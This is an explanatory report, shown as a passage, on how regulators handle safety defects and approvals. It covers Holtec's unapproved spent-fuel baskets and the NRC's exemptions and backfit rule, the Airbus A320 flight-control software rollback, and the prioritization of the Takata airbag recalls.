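At first the NRC rated the safety significance low, because Holtec's results showed that the baskets would stay essentially intact. Its staff then examined tip-over results more closely while reviewing a Holtec application to add two more basket designs. *Safety Determination of a Potential Structural Failure of the Fuel Basket* (Rivera-Varona, 2024) explains that the stress in parts of several baskets appeared to exceed 90 per cent of the material's ultimate strength, and in some places the stress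 at which it fractures. Anomalies in the results also pointed to modelling errors that might make the baskets look stronger than they were. Some of these problems affected the four designs already in use.

The staff could no longer conclude that the baskets would survive a fall, so it assumed they would not. In this scenario the basket collapses, the metal tubes around the fuel break, and some of the fuel crumbles into rubble. But the canister stays sealed and keeps out water, which would slow neutrons and make a chain reaction much easier. Without water, even uranium metal cannot sustain a chain reaction unless at least 5.4 per cent of it is uranium-235, and at that concentration it would take an enormous mass. The fuel in the casks was less than 5 per cent uranium-235 when new. It has since been partly used up, and it is an oxide, which is less reactive than the metal. After the collapse,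 it would also be mixed with the neutron-absorbing remains of the basket.

Rivera-Varona concluded that a basket failure would have very low safety significance and that loaded casks needed no immediate action. The argument about the chain reaction is strong because it holds even if the basket fails, but it depends entirely on the canister surviving. The evidence for that comes from the same tip-over analyses whose treatment of the basket the staff had come to doubt, although they found no fault with the treatment of the canister. Nobody had calculated the temperatures in a canister lying on its side with rubble in it, so the staff relied on general reasoning about heat. Workers could still recover the canister after such an accident, but perhaps not the individual fuel assemblies.

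In September 2023 the NRC was considering escalated enforcement. In January 2024 it issued three violations at Severity Level IV, the lowest of its four levels.

### Why the plants needed exemptions

American nuclear plants can store fuel in dry casks under a general licence, without a separate application, if each cask conforms to an NRC certificate. No certificate covered the bolted baskets, so every plant that had loaded one was in violation, even though Holtec had designed it. The plants bore some of the blame because an operator that adopts a maker's change must do its own review of that change.

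The four exemptions below covered 16 loaded canisters and 19 still to be loaded. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, runs all the plants except Hatch, which Southern Nuclear runs.

| Plant | Exemption granted | Canisters already loaded | Canisters still to load | Loading to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Cities, Illinois | 30 April 2024 | None covered | 4 | June 2024 |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 20 May 2024 | 9 | 6 | July 2024 |
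| Hatch, Georgia | 11 October 2024 | 3 | 5 | April 2025 |
| LaSalle, Illinois | 20 December 2024 | 4 | 4 | June 2025 |

Leaving loaded canisters alone avoids the risks of moving the fuel. To comply, workers would have to open each canister, flood it, lift out the fuel and load it into another one. They would receive a radiation dose, and they might drop something. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant* (2024) repeats the company's argument that this work would bring no added safety benefit, which is correct if the original canister works as intended.

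Operators argued that they needed to load more canisters to free space in the pools where fuel cools. They want enough room in the pool to unload a whole reactor core. A crowded pool is also harder to cool, and workers have to move fuel around more often to make room. Loading crews and equipment are scarce, so operators book them years ahead. The NRC (2024) accepted these arguments in its notice for Quad Cities and, in similar words, in those for the other plants. None of the four notices gives a figure for how full the pool was or how much a delay would raise the risk.

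### Was it right to allow more loading?

The permission is easier to defend at plants that planned to load canisters soon after the violations. Quad Cities planned to load in June 2024, four months after the violations, and Calvert Cliffs planned to load in July. Neither had much chance of getting different canisters in time.

The Hatch plant had more time. Southern Nuclear moved its 2024 loading to April 2025 and ordered five canisters of the approved design. The NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company; Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (2024) explains that the company still wanted an exemption because delivery was not guaranteed. The request was prudent, but the NRC could easily have required the company to use the approved canisters if they arrived, and it did not.

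At LaSalle, about 16 months passed between the violations and the planned loading. According to the NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; LaSalle County Station Units 1 and 2* (2025), Constellation considered asking Holtec for eight compliant canisters but expected that Holtec could not make them in time. It also considered waiting for an amendment to the cask's certificate, but waiting would have taken crews away from other plants. The amendment was due to take effect on 27 May 2025, and loading was to begin in June.

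If the staff's analysis is right, a few more canisters add very little risk, so the better objection to the exemptions is that loading is hard to undo. Once a canister is loaded, enforcing compliance would do more harm than good, much as installing the Flamanville vessel made its bottom almost impossible to reject. The maker also loses little by having skipped the approval, because its customers can keep using the canisters they bought. The exemptions for spring 2024 look justified, but those for 2025 should at least have required operators to use approved canisters if they could get them.

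### How the design became acceptable

The NRC approved a new calculation, with new acceptance criteria based on stress, rather than making Holtec go back to the original one. The criteria came with an amendment for the HI-STORM FW cask, the type at Calvert Cliffs, which the agency announced in its *List of Approved Spent Fuel Storage Casks* (2024). The following March, the NRC's *List of Approved Spent Fuel Storage Casks* (2025) extended the approach to the HI-STORM 100, the type at the other three plants. The agency found that the cask would contain the fuel, shield the radiation and prevent a chain reaction in every accident it had evaluated.

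Changing the acceptance criteria after a doubtful result invites suspicion, but the NRC reviewed the new criteria before approving them, as should have happened in 2020.

The 2025 amendment applies only to new casks made and used under it, though plants with existing casks may choose to adopt it. For plants that had already loaded bolted baskets, the NRC instead adopted an interim enforcement policy in August 2025. Under this policy, it takes no action against a plant for a violation that results from the cask maker's failure to follow the change rule. The agency reasoned that pursuing both companies for one mistake was inefficient.

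In the NRC's *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC, Indian Point Energy Center* (2026), inspectors applied the policy to a closed plant in New York that had loaded its first bolted basket in August 2022. The reasoning fits this plant badly because its operator is a Holtec company. The NRC still expects the operator to comply once the agency deals with the underlying violation, but the inspectors gave no date. New canisters have a route to proper approval, but some of the old ones remain out of compliance and the NRC has chosen not to act. According to a later NRC evaluation, Holtec has contested findings from a 2025 inspection under the same change rule.

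### When a regulator may reverse its own approval

The NRC had never approved the bolted baskets, so it was free to object to them. When its staff have accepted something and later change their minds, the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits what it can require of the operator. A backfit is a change to a plant or its procedures that results from a new rule, or from a new or different staff interpretation of an old one. The NRC may normally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase justifies the cost.

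Suppose a modification makes a certain accident less likely by 1 in 100,000 per year at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that the accident would expose the public to 10 million person-millisieverts. The expected saving is

10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 20 = 2,000 person-millisieverts

In 2022 the NRC set the value of avoiding radiation at $5,200 per person-rem, or $520 per person-millisievert. At that rate, the radiation avoided by the modification is worth about $1 million. If the modification costs $5 million, that benefit alone does not justify it, though the NRC would also count other benefits, such as avoided property damage.

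Under the backfit rule, cost does not matter if a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The NRC can also skip the cost-benefit analysis if the change is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with its licence or the agency's rules. When it adopted the rule in 1985, the agency explained that this compliance exception was for operators who had failed to meet known and established standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A change based on a new interpretation of compliance would still need the full analysis. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, so the wording of the backfit rule and the exemption tests may change.

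### Byron and Braidwood

Byron and Braidwood are two plants in Illinois with two reactors each. Exelon owned them when the NRC's staff tried to reverse two earlier approvals.

The dispute was about what happens if the emergency cooling pumps start by mistake. They can fill the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure and normally has steam at the top. The tank's safety valves then release water instead of steam. If a valve sticks open, the reactor keeps losing cooling water, which turns a fairly ordinary malfunction into an accident. The plants' design basis does not allow such a malfunction to become more serious by itself.

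In 2001 the staff approved an increase in the plants' power, based on an analysis in which the valves released water and closed again. They accepted a related analysis in 2004. In October 2015 the staff told Exelon that these approvals had been mistakes and that the plants did not comply with the rules. The staff relied on the compliance exception, so they did not compare costs with benefits.

Exelon appealed, but the head of the office that had issued the decision upheld it in May 2016. The company then appealed to the agency's top staff official, Victor McCree, who appointed a review panel. The panel found that the reviewers in 2001 and 2004 had known about the valves and used their engineering judgement. The staff in 2015 wanted better proof that the valves would close, but no established standard had required it at the time. The staff's position was a new opinion rather than the discovery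 of a factual mistake, so the compliance exception did not cover it. McCree granted the appeal in September 2016.

The decision meant the staff had to show that a change was worth its cost, or that the public lacked adequate protection without it. It did not establish that the valves would work.

### Stability or correction

Operators spend large sums in reliance on an approval. If new reviewers could freely reopen old judgements, an approval would be worth little, and operators might put off useful improvements for fear of drawing attention to the rest of the plant. New reviewers can also be wrong. The backfit rule requires them to produce evidence that a change would improve safety, rather than just disagree with the earlier judgement.

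However, people near a plant are no safer because the regulator's mistake is an old one. A rule that protects past approvals is most dangerous when the original review was careless, because the operator can cite that review in response to every later doubt. The industry did this with Hemyc, when it declined to run new fire tests because the NRC had accepted the original ones.

The distinction between a mistake of fact and a change of opinion works well in some cases, such as Thermo-Lag. That was mostly a mistake of fact, since the plants needed barriers that lasted one or three hours and had no evidence that theirs would. The distinction works less well for untested assumptions. The belief that pilots would respond quickly to a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software was a judgement when the aircraft was approved, and two crashes showed that it was false. Under a rule like the NRC's,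 an official who doubted it before the first crash might have had to prove that a change was worth the money. A better rule would give judgements less protection if they don't rest on relevant tests, however long ago the regulator accepted them.

### Petitions that a defect does not matter

Under American vehicle law, a maker that has reported a safety defect must notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge, unless it persuades NHTSA that the defect is inconsequential to safety. The agency publishes the maker's petition and invites comments before it decides. The maker bears the burden of proof, unlike in a backfit.

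General Motors (GM) filed the first of several such petitions in November 2016, for pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles with Takata airbag inflators, which can burst if their propellant deteriorates. GM argued that its inflators had a different design and were exposed to milder conditions inside these large vehicles. It estimated that about 67,000 of them had deployed in crashes without a known rupture. It also paid for an ageing study, which predicted many more years of safe use.

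If every inflator had the same chance of bursting, 67,000 deployments without a rupture would put that chance below about 1 in 22,000, with 95 per cent confidence. But the risk grows with age, heat and humidity, so a good record among younger inflators is weak evidence of how safe the same parts will be ten years later. NHTSA concluded that GM's inflators were at risk of the same kind of explosion as the others and refused the petitions in November 2020. GM then had to recall 5.9 million vehicles in the United States.

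The agency had good grounds to refuse GM's petition, but it took four years to decide, partly because it waited for GM's study. Meanwhile, the vehicles went unrepaired and their inflators aged. Decisions on such petitions should have a deadline, particularly when the defect gets worse with time.

### Congress and the crew-alerting deadline

A legislature can also exempt a product from a rule, and it does not have to apply a regulator's tests. In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law restricting the certification of new airliner types. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify one unless its crew-alerting system distinguished warnings by urgency and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737's older system does not meet that standard, and two variants, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were still waiting for certification when the deadline arrived.

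Boeing argued that pilots who switch between variants are safer when the cockpits are the same, and the MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already flying with the old system. The pilots' union at American Airlines opposed an extension. Mixed cockpits do cause errors, but confusing alerts had also made things harder for the crews in both crashes.

Two days after the deadline, a new law lifted the requirement for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, Congress required the whole MAX family to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other instruments, which makes a single faulty sensor less dangerous. It also required a way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft must have both from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must retrofit existing ones within three years of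 the certification.

This compromise was better than a plain extension because it requires improvements to hundreds of aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. Its weakness is that the retrofit period starts only when the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and the law sets no latest date for that certification. The revised deadline for the Flamanville lid also depends on an event rather than a date. At the end of 2025, three years after the compromise, the FAA had still not certified the MAX 10, so the retrofit period had not begun.

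## Withdrawing faulty software: the Airbus A320 flight-control update

Congress gave airlines three years to retrofit the 737 MAX. In November 2025, EASA gave the operators of about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft little more than a day to change the software in their flight-control computers. Most operators were able to meet the deadline because the remedy was a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the software. The rollback had a drawback, because Airbus had introduced the newer version to make the aircraft safer.

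### Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the A320 lost about 100 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The crew diverted to Tampa. Of the 124 people on board, 22 had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

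On an A320, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two of these computers, the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), control the ailerons on the wings and the elevators at the tail, which raise and lower the nose.

JetBlue at first treated the problem as a fault in one computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report to the FAA, in which JetBlue attributed the problem to the second ELAC based on flight data. Mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its tests. Replacing a computer fixes a production fault, but not a design fault in software that the new computer also runs.

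The ELACs went to a plant in France owned by their manufacturer, Thales, to be examined in front of NTSB investigators. Meanwhile, Airbus reviewed the whole control system and came to suspect the design of the newest ELAC software, version L104. It alerted airlines on 28 November, 29 days after the incident.

### How radiation can change a number

A computer stores data as bits, each either 0 or 1. A single high-energy particle, such as a neutron or a cosmic ray, can flip a bit without damaging the chip. The eight-bit number 00000101 is 5. If the last bit flips, the number becomes 4, but if the first bit flips, it becomes 133.

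Such flips are common at cruising altitude, where there is less air overhead to stop the particles. 24tv.ua's *Чи загрожують екстремальні сонячні бурі літакам і їхнім пасажирам* reports that University of Surrey researchers estimated that one memory chip of a kind used in flight equipment has a flip about every 200 flying hours. At the peak of the strongest directly measured solar storm, it would have one every five minutes. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such chip and flew 3,000 hours a year, they would have about 90,000 flips a year in total under normal conditions. Almost all of these must be harmless, because otherwise pilots would notice them constantly.

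Designers expect bits to flip and build in defences that keep these flips harmless. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the main ones. Error-correcting memory repairs flipped bits, though it does not protect the small stores inside the processor. Several computers can do the same calculation and outvote one that gets a different answer. Software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the other two.

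A new software version can make unchanged hardware more vulnerable. Particles flip bits at the same rate whichever version is running, but the software determines what each bit is used for. Suppose one version recalculates a value from the sensors many times a second. A flipped bit then makes the value wrong for a few hundredths of a second, too briefly to move the aircraft much. If a later version stores that value and keeps using it, the same flip can have a lasting effect. A new function may also move the elevators whenever a certain bit is 1, so a flip could trigger that movement.

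Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests something like the last possibility. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the program lacked protections such as triple copies. He calls this a guess.

Ladkin also wondered whether computers with L104 had different, more sensitive hardware, because EASA's order referred to replacing them. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since under Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) mechanics load the old software version onto the same computer on many aircraft. But hardware probably plays some part. The affected model is the ELAC B, and Airbus said that no software version for another model, the ELAC E, has the problem. If one of those versions, E104, does the same job as L104, as its name suggests, the weakness lies in the combination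 of software and computer.

### What investigators have established

The explanation that most news reports gave, a solar storm upsetting the flight controls, came from Airbus. The evidence for each part of the story differs:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft pitched down on its own and lost about 100 feet | NTSB | Established |
| The design of the ELAC software contributed | Airbus, in a preliminary assessment | Possible, according to the NTSB, whose investigation was still open in January 2026 |
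| Intense solar radiation can corrupt critical data in an ELAC B with L104 | Airbus | Absent from EASA's directives and the NTSB's preliminary report |
| It happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other | BEA | Likely, on preliminary data |
| L104 had a new function with too little protection | Daniels | A guess |

In July 2026, EASA supported the software part of the explanation but did not mention the sun. It described the problem as a susceptibility "introduced by a software update" and linked it to the JetBlue flight.

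The solar explanation is uncertain. The flight was over the Gulf of Mexico, where the Earth's magnetic field provides more shielding than on polar routes. On 11 November, 12 days after the incident, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to four times its normal level, according to the Surrey study. Thousands of A320s were still flying with L104, yet EASA's directives mention only the earlier incident. Radiation may still have been the cause, because ordinary cosmic rays flip bits every day and one could have hit a critical bit by chance. But Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* goes too far in treating the solar link as settled.

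According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, passengers suing the two companies allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault when control switched between ELACs. They also point out that the French investigators mentioned a switch but not radiation. The second argument is weak because the French notice repeated early American information, which the NTSB had published by 7 November, three weeks before Airbus announced its finding. The two explanations are also compatible, since corrupted data could have made one computer fail and the other take over.

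It is also unclear whose software was at fault. According to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Thales told Reuters that the function in question runs on software it is not responsible for.

EASA had good reason to act on a suspicion, because the feared outcome was a sudden elevator movement violent enough to break the aircraft, and the remedy took a few hours. A solar storm also affects every aircraft in the air at once, so an average failure rate would understate the danger during one. EASA published no probability, so outsiders cannot compare its deadline with the reaction time its own formula would give.

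### The order and the repair

Airbus signed its alert at 17:11 French time on Friday 28 November and asked airlines to make the change before the next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this compulsory from 23:59 UTC on Saturday, almost 32 hours after the alert, so airlines could do much of the work during overnight stops.

After the deadline, an unmodified aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could work on it. It could not use routes that require special permission to fly far from a diversion airport. The FAA issued a matching order the same day.

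The older version, L103+, reached the aircraft in different ways depending on the equipment:

| Equipment | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Computers that accept new software, in an aircraft with a loading system | Load L103+ onto both |
| Computers that accept new software, in an aircraft without a loading system | Replace both with computers running L103+ |
| Computers that do not accept new software | Replace both with computers running L103+ |

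To load the software, a mechanic read the part numbers to confirm that the computers had L104, then isolated one computer and loaded the other. After checking the new part number, the mechanic repeated the process on the computer that had been isolated. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) puts the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the American fleet, excluding parts.

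Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 1,000 of the oldest affected aircraft needed different hardware. ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* reported a warning that hundreds might be out of service for weeks. But on 1 December, Airbus announced that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* (2025). Either far fewer aircraft needed new computers than the early reports suggested, or airlines obtained the computers much faster than expected.

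The disruption varied between airlines. By Saturday morning American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix, and Wizz Air had finished overnight. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways cancelled about 90 flights each. The Colombian airline Avianca had to fix 70 per cent of its fleet and stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

### What the rollback removed

L104 was part of Safety Beyond Standard, a programme Airbus set up to improve its aircraft "beyond requirements" (Airbus, *A320 family Digest of available enhancements*, 2026). One aim is to prevent loss of control in flight, a major cause of fatal accidents.

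Normally, an A320's computers stop the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose lift. After certain failures, the aircraft switches to a mode called alternate law, which has fewer protections. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a software upgrade that limits the nose-up angle in this mode. If a pilot keeps pulling back, the limit delays the stall and leaves more time to recover.

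L104 probably contained this upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under "Enhanced flight envelope protection availability", and the 2026 leaflet uses the same heading for the nose-up limit. According to the leaflet, 20 per cent of A320s had the limit in February 2026. About 60 per cent of the fleet had needed the rollback three months earlier. A share this low would make sense if L104 had provided the limit, because the rollback would then have removed it, but Airbus gave no figure for the period before the rollback.

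Returning to the older software was almost certainly the safer choice in November 2025. It meant losing L104's nose-up limit in alternate law, but that limit helps only after something else has failed and a pilot has then pulled back for too long, whereas the fault in L104 might appear on any flight. The older version also kept the standard protections. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits flight-envelope protections with a 90 per cent reduction in loss-of-control incidents compared with the previous generation of aircraft, and most of that benefit does not depend on L104.

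It is harder to say how long that stays true, because neither EASA nor Airbus published a comparison of the two risks. EASA's emergency directive does not mention the lost protection. In its alert, Airbus named the safety programme only in the titles of the modifications and said it would send flight crews a separate notice about the effects. A small loss of protection adds little risk over a few weeks, but the risk accumulates over years in a fleet of thousands.

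A rollback can also undo fixes that a regulator has made compulsory, so the older version has to be checked for them. The ELAC has had several such fixes. According to a US Department of Transportation summary, an earlier American directive required airlines to replace versions L83 and L91 with L97+, which was better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors. Blocked sensors could make the computers activate a protection when nothing was wrong. Airlines that went back as far as L91 would have restored this hazard while removing the new one. L103+ was recent enough to avoid this problem.

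### What changed in 2026

EASA proposed a revised directive in April 2026, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), on 8 July. It keeps the ban on putting L104 back into the affected aircraft. The emergency directive had allowed airlines to install only L103+. The main change is that they may now also install any later ELAC that Airbus has approved for the aircraft, except L104.

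If Airbus develops a corrected successor that restores the lost protection, airlines can therefore install it without waiting for EASA to rewrite the directive. EASA did not name a successor. It also set no deadline for restoring the protection, presumably because the improvement was never compulsory, whereas airlines had about a day to fix the problem that made the aircraft unsafe.

The new directive also required operators to amend the flight manual within seven days of 22 July. A manual written for the L104 software could lead pilots to expect help that the aircraft no longer gives. Airbus had begun issuing instructions about this on 29 November, the day after the alert, so many airlines may have amended their manuals long before the directive. Still, EASA took almost eight months to make the change compulsory, and it would have been better to do so within weeks of the rollback.

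### Why the fix took days

Airbus already had an approved version without the fault, L103+. It needed no new design, flight tests or certification, so reinstalling it could start as soon as Airbus identified L104 as the problem. Boeing had no sound earlier version of MCAS to go back to, which is partly why the 737 MAX repair took two years. Airbus still had to tell airlines to ignore restrictions in the parts catalogue on reinstalling the old version.

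Good version records were just as important. Airbus could list the affected aircraft by modification number, and each computer had a part number that identified its software. The American order covered 2,007 aircraft by model, but only about 550 needed work. Without those records, airlines would have had to inspect all 2,007 before flying them.

Identifying an affected aircraft required more than the software version. Among A320s with the older type of engine, the alert covered only those that also had upturned wingtips, called sharklets, or a particular setting for reducing the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain why in the alert, but both features affect the forces on the wings, so the choice may have been related to the fear of structural damage. Despite having excellent records, Airbus revised the alert twice, later the same day and again on 29 November. EASA says the revisions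 clarified which aircraft were affected.

Finally, the airlines had trained mechanics where the work was needed. At three hours each, 6,000 aircraft need 18,000 hours of labour, which airlines could spread over thousands of mechanics who already knew the procedures from the maintenance manual and had the authority to return an aircraft to service. Carmakers can avoid most of this labour by sending software to cars over the mobile network, but Airbus needed someone at each aircraft. It asked airlines to report back within a week of doing the work so that it could track which aircraft had the older version.

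## Replacing a part across a whole fleet, and when replacement is the greater risk

Airlines put older software back on nearly all of the 6,000 affected Airbus aircraft within a few days. Reinstalling software requires no spare parts, and every airline knew where its aircraft were. But when carmakers had to replace airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, there were too few replacements for years, and many of the cars were so old that their makers no longer knew who owned them. The American recall covers about 67 million inflators.

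Defective Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States, according to the NHTSA count in WHMI's *Stellantis Issues 'Do Not Drive' Alert for 225,000 Older US Vehicles* (2026). By January 2021, carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators, or 75 per cent, as NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) records.

Replacing some medical implants is dangerous even when a spare is easy to get. In 2007 the American company Medtronic stopped selling Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, because it was prone to fracture. The general advice to doctors was to leave working wires in place.

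### Why the inflators burst

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of solid propellant. In a crash, an electrical spark lights the propellant, which burns quickly but in a controlled way and fills the airbag with gas. Takata used a form of ammonium nitrate as its propellant. No other major manufacturer did, according to *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, a report by the recall's independent monitor (Buretta, 2017).

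Over the years, moisture from the air gets into the canister, and repeated heating and cooling helps break down the propellant. The propellant then burns too fast, the pressure tears the canister apart, and pieces of steel fly through the airbag at the driver or passenger. Several of the deaths happened in minor crashes.

NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) attributes most of the ruptures to a combination of time, temperature changes and moisture. Every inflator of this design had the defect, but the danger depended on the car's age and where it had been kept, so an old car in Florida was a much more urgent case than a new one in Maine.

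The danger was far greater in a class of vehicles that the industry called "Alpha". They had inflators whose propellant had already absorbed moisture in Takata's factory, and tests suggested that at least half of these inflators might burst when the airbag deployed.

Testing could also miss the danger. In December 2015, a driver in South Carolina died when the inflator in his 2006 Ford Ranger burst. Nobody had recalled that type of driver's inflator, because a programme that included 1,900 tests on parts from the most humid states had found no ruptures. But 1,900 tests without a rupture rule out only rates above about 1 in 630, at 95 per cent confidence, and a lower rate could still mean many ruptures in a part fitted to a large number of cars. South Carolina was not then on the list of high-humidity states, though NHTSA later added it, along with California.

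### Which cars get the first spares

By November 2014, carmakers had repaired only about 6 per cent of the vehicles recalled for air bags, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). NHTSA had allowed regional recalls until that month, when it demanded a nationwide one. Takata replied that a nationwide recall could lead to deaths by worsening the shortage of parts.

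Takata was right about the shortage of replacement inflators, though it had an obvious interest in a smaller recall. Fitting an inflator to a car in a cool state makes a driver in Florida wait longer for one. But a regional recall misses some cars because they move between states. The sensible answer is to recall every car but decide which ones get parts first.

Inflators vary in shape and size between car models, so a part for one model generally does not fit another. Suppliers had to set up production lines for old models and test the new parts before they could deliver any, so adding factories could not solve the problem quickly.

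A small invented example shows how much the order of repairs matters. Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 cars to repair and receives 1,000 inflators a week, so the work takes 100 weeks. Group A has 20,000 old cars from humid places, with 20 ruptures per million car-weeks. Group B has 80,000 newer cars from cool places, with 1 rupture per million car-weeks. For each group,

expected ruptures = number of cars × weekly rupture rate × average wait in weeks

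If owners from both groups turn up at random, the average car in each group waits 50 weeks. If group A goes first, its cars are finished after 20 weeks and wait 10 weeks on average, while the average car in group B waits 60.

| Order of repairs | Average wait, group A | Average wait, group B | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 50 weeks | 50 weeks | 20 + 4 = 24 |
| Highest risk first | 10 weeks | 60 weeks | 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 |

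Ranking the cars prevents about 15 ruptures with the same number of parts. This is more effective than doubling the supply. With 2,000 inflators a week and no ranking, the carmaker should still expect 12 ruptures. However, ranking leads to 0.8 more ruptures in group B, so some people bear a slightly higher risk for the benefit of others.

NHTSA applied the same principle in its Coordinated Remedy Order of November 2015, which sorted vehicles into priority groups by age, exposure to heat and humidity, and whether the inflator was on the driver's or passenger's side. Ridella, a NHTSA official, put the first three groups at about 6, 11 and 2 million vehicles. Carmakers had to have enough parts for these groups by March, September and December 2016 respectively, and to finish the repairs by the end of 2017.

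In 2016 NHTSA extended the recall to all of Takata's front inflators that had ammonium nitrate but no drying agent. The recall now had 12 groups of cars, and carmakers did not have to start replacing inflators in the last group until September 2020. For the newer groups, the agency also set quarterly targets for completed replacements: 15 per cent of the cars after the first quarter, 50 per cent after the third and 100 per cent after the tenth.

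A good ranking did not ensure that the repairs happened on time. Twelve carmakers missed the Takata recall deadline at the end of 2017, having repaired 65 per cent of the 20 million vehicles in the most urgent groups, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018).

### New inflators of the same kind

While better parts were scarce, some carmakers replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same design. The propellant takes years to degrade, so a new inflator is at first much safer than the old one. NHTSA accepted these "like-for-like" parts as an interim measure and required carmakers to replace them later.

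The same reasoning let dealers sell new cars with such inflators. Toyota listed several models that might still be in showrooms and noted that they were not yet under recall. NHTSA considered the inflators an unreasonable risk only after long exposure to moisture and changing temperatures.

In 2017 Buretta expected the second round of repairs to cover about 4.1 million vehicles. FOX 13 News' *Toyota revisits Takata airbag recalls* puts Toyota's share at 928,000. WHDH reported that Honda recalled another 1.6 million vehicles for the same reason.

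The interim part was clearly worth fitting in an Alpha car, because it replaced an inflator that might have an even chance of bursting. For a low-risk car it was often better to wait for the final part, because a car with an interim part has to come back years later, when it is older and may have changed hands. If 30 per cent of those 4.1 million cars never returned, more than 1.2 million would be on the road or in a scrapyard with an ageing interim inflator, even though the records once showed the defective part as replaced.

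### When owners should stop driving

Most owners of recalled cars could keep driving while they waited for a part. The inflator is dangerous only if the airbag deploys, which happens to few cars each year, and many households have no other way to get to work.

That judgement can change when the chance of rupture is very high. In 2016 NHTSA warned that certain Honda and Acura cars were far more dangerous than other recalled vehicles and urged their owners to call a dealer immediately. It can also change once enough parts are available. By late 2017 the shortage had largely ended, so an owner might be without the car for a few days rather than a year.

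Carmakers have since repeatedly warned owners of old, unrepaired cars to stop driving them. In November 2022, after three deaths that year, Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, warned the owners of 276,000 vehicles. According to Shepardson (2024), it warned the owners of 29,000 Dodge Ram pickups in 2023 after another death, and Nissan warned the owners of nearly 84,000 vehicles in May 2024. In February 2026 Stellantis warned the owners of another 225,000, although it had by then repaired about 95 per cent of the vehicles in its original recalls.

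The warnings make sense because the remaining inflators get more dangerous every year, but the warnings have to reach people who never responded to the recall.

### The last cars

In the invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of the owners in group A never bring their cars in. Those 6,000 cars would have a rupture about every eight weeks, or 12 over the 100 weeks, which is more than the whole risk-first campaign was expected to have. Once parts are plentiful, finding the owners matters more than the order of repairs.

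NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87 per cent for cars up to three years old. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, but older ones go to independent garages or get no regular service. More than three-quarters of the vehicles in the Takata recall in 2017 were over ten years old, so the 75 per cent completion rate by early 2021 was better than it looks, though still poor for a defective part that can kill people.

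Carmakers mostly find owners through state registration records. In one trial, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of this information was wrong. NHTSA says two carmakers reported that when they found a new address, the car had a new owner 73 per cent of the time. Federal law bans the sale of a new car with an open recall but generally lets dealers sell a used one, so a defective car can pass to someone who has never received a letter about the defect.

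A recalled car may go unrepaired even when the manufacturer has the owner's correct name. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reports a death in Kentucky in a 2002 Accord. Honda had recalled the car in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to reach the owner, who had bought it in 2008, but the car was never repaired.

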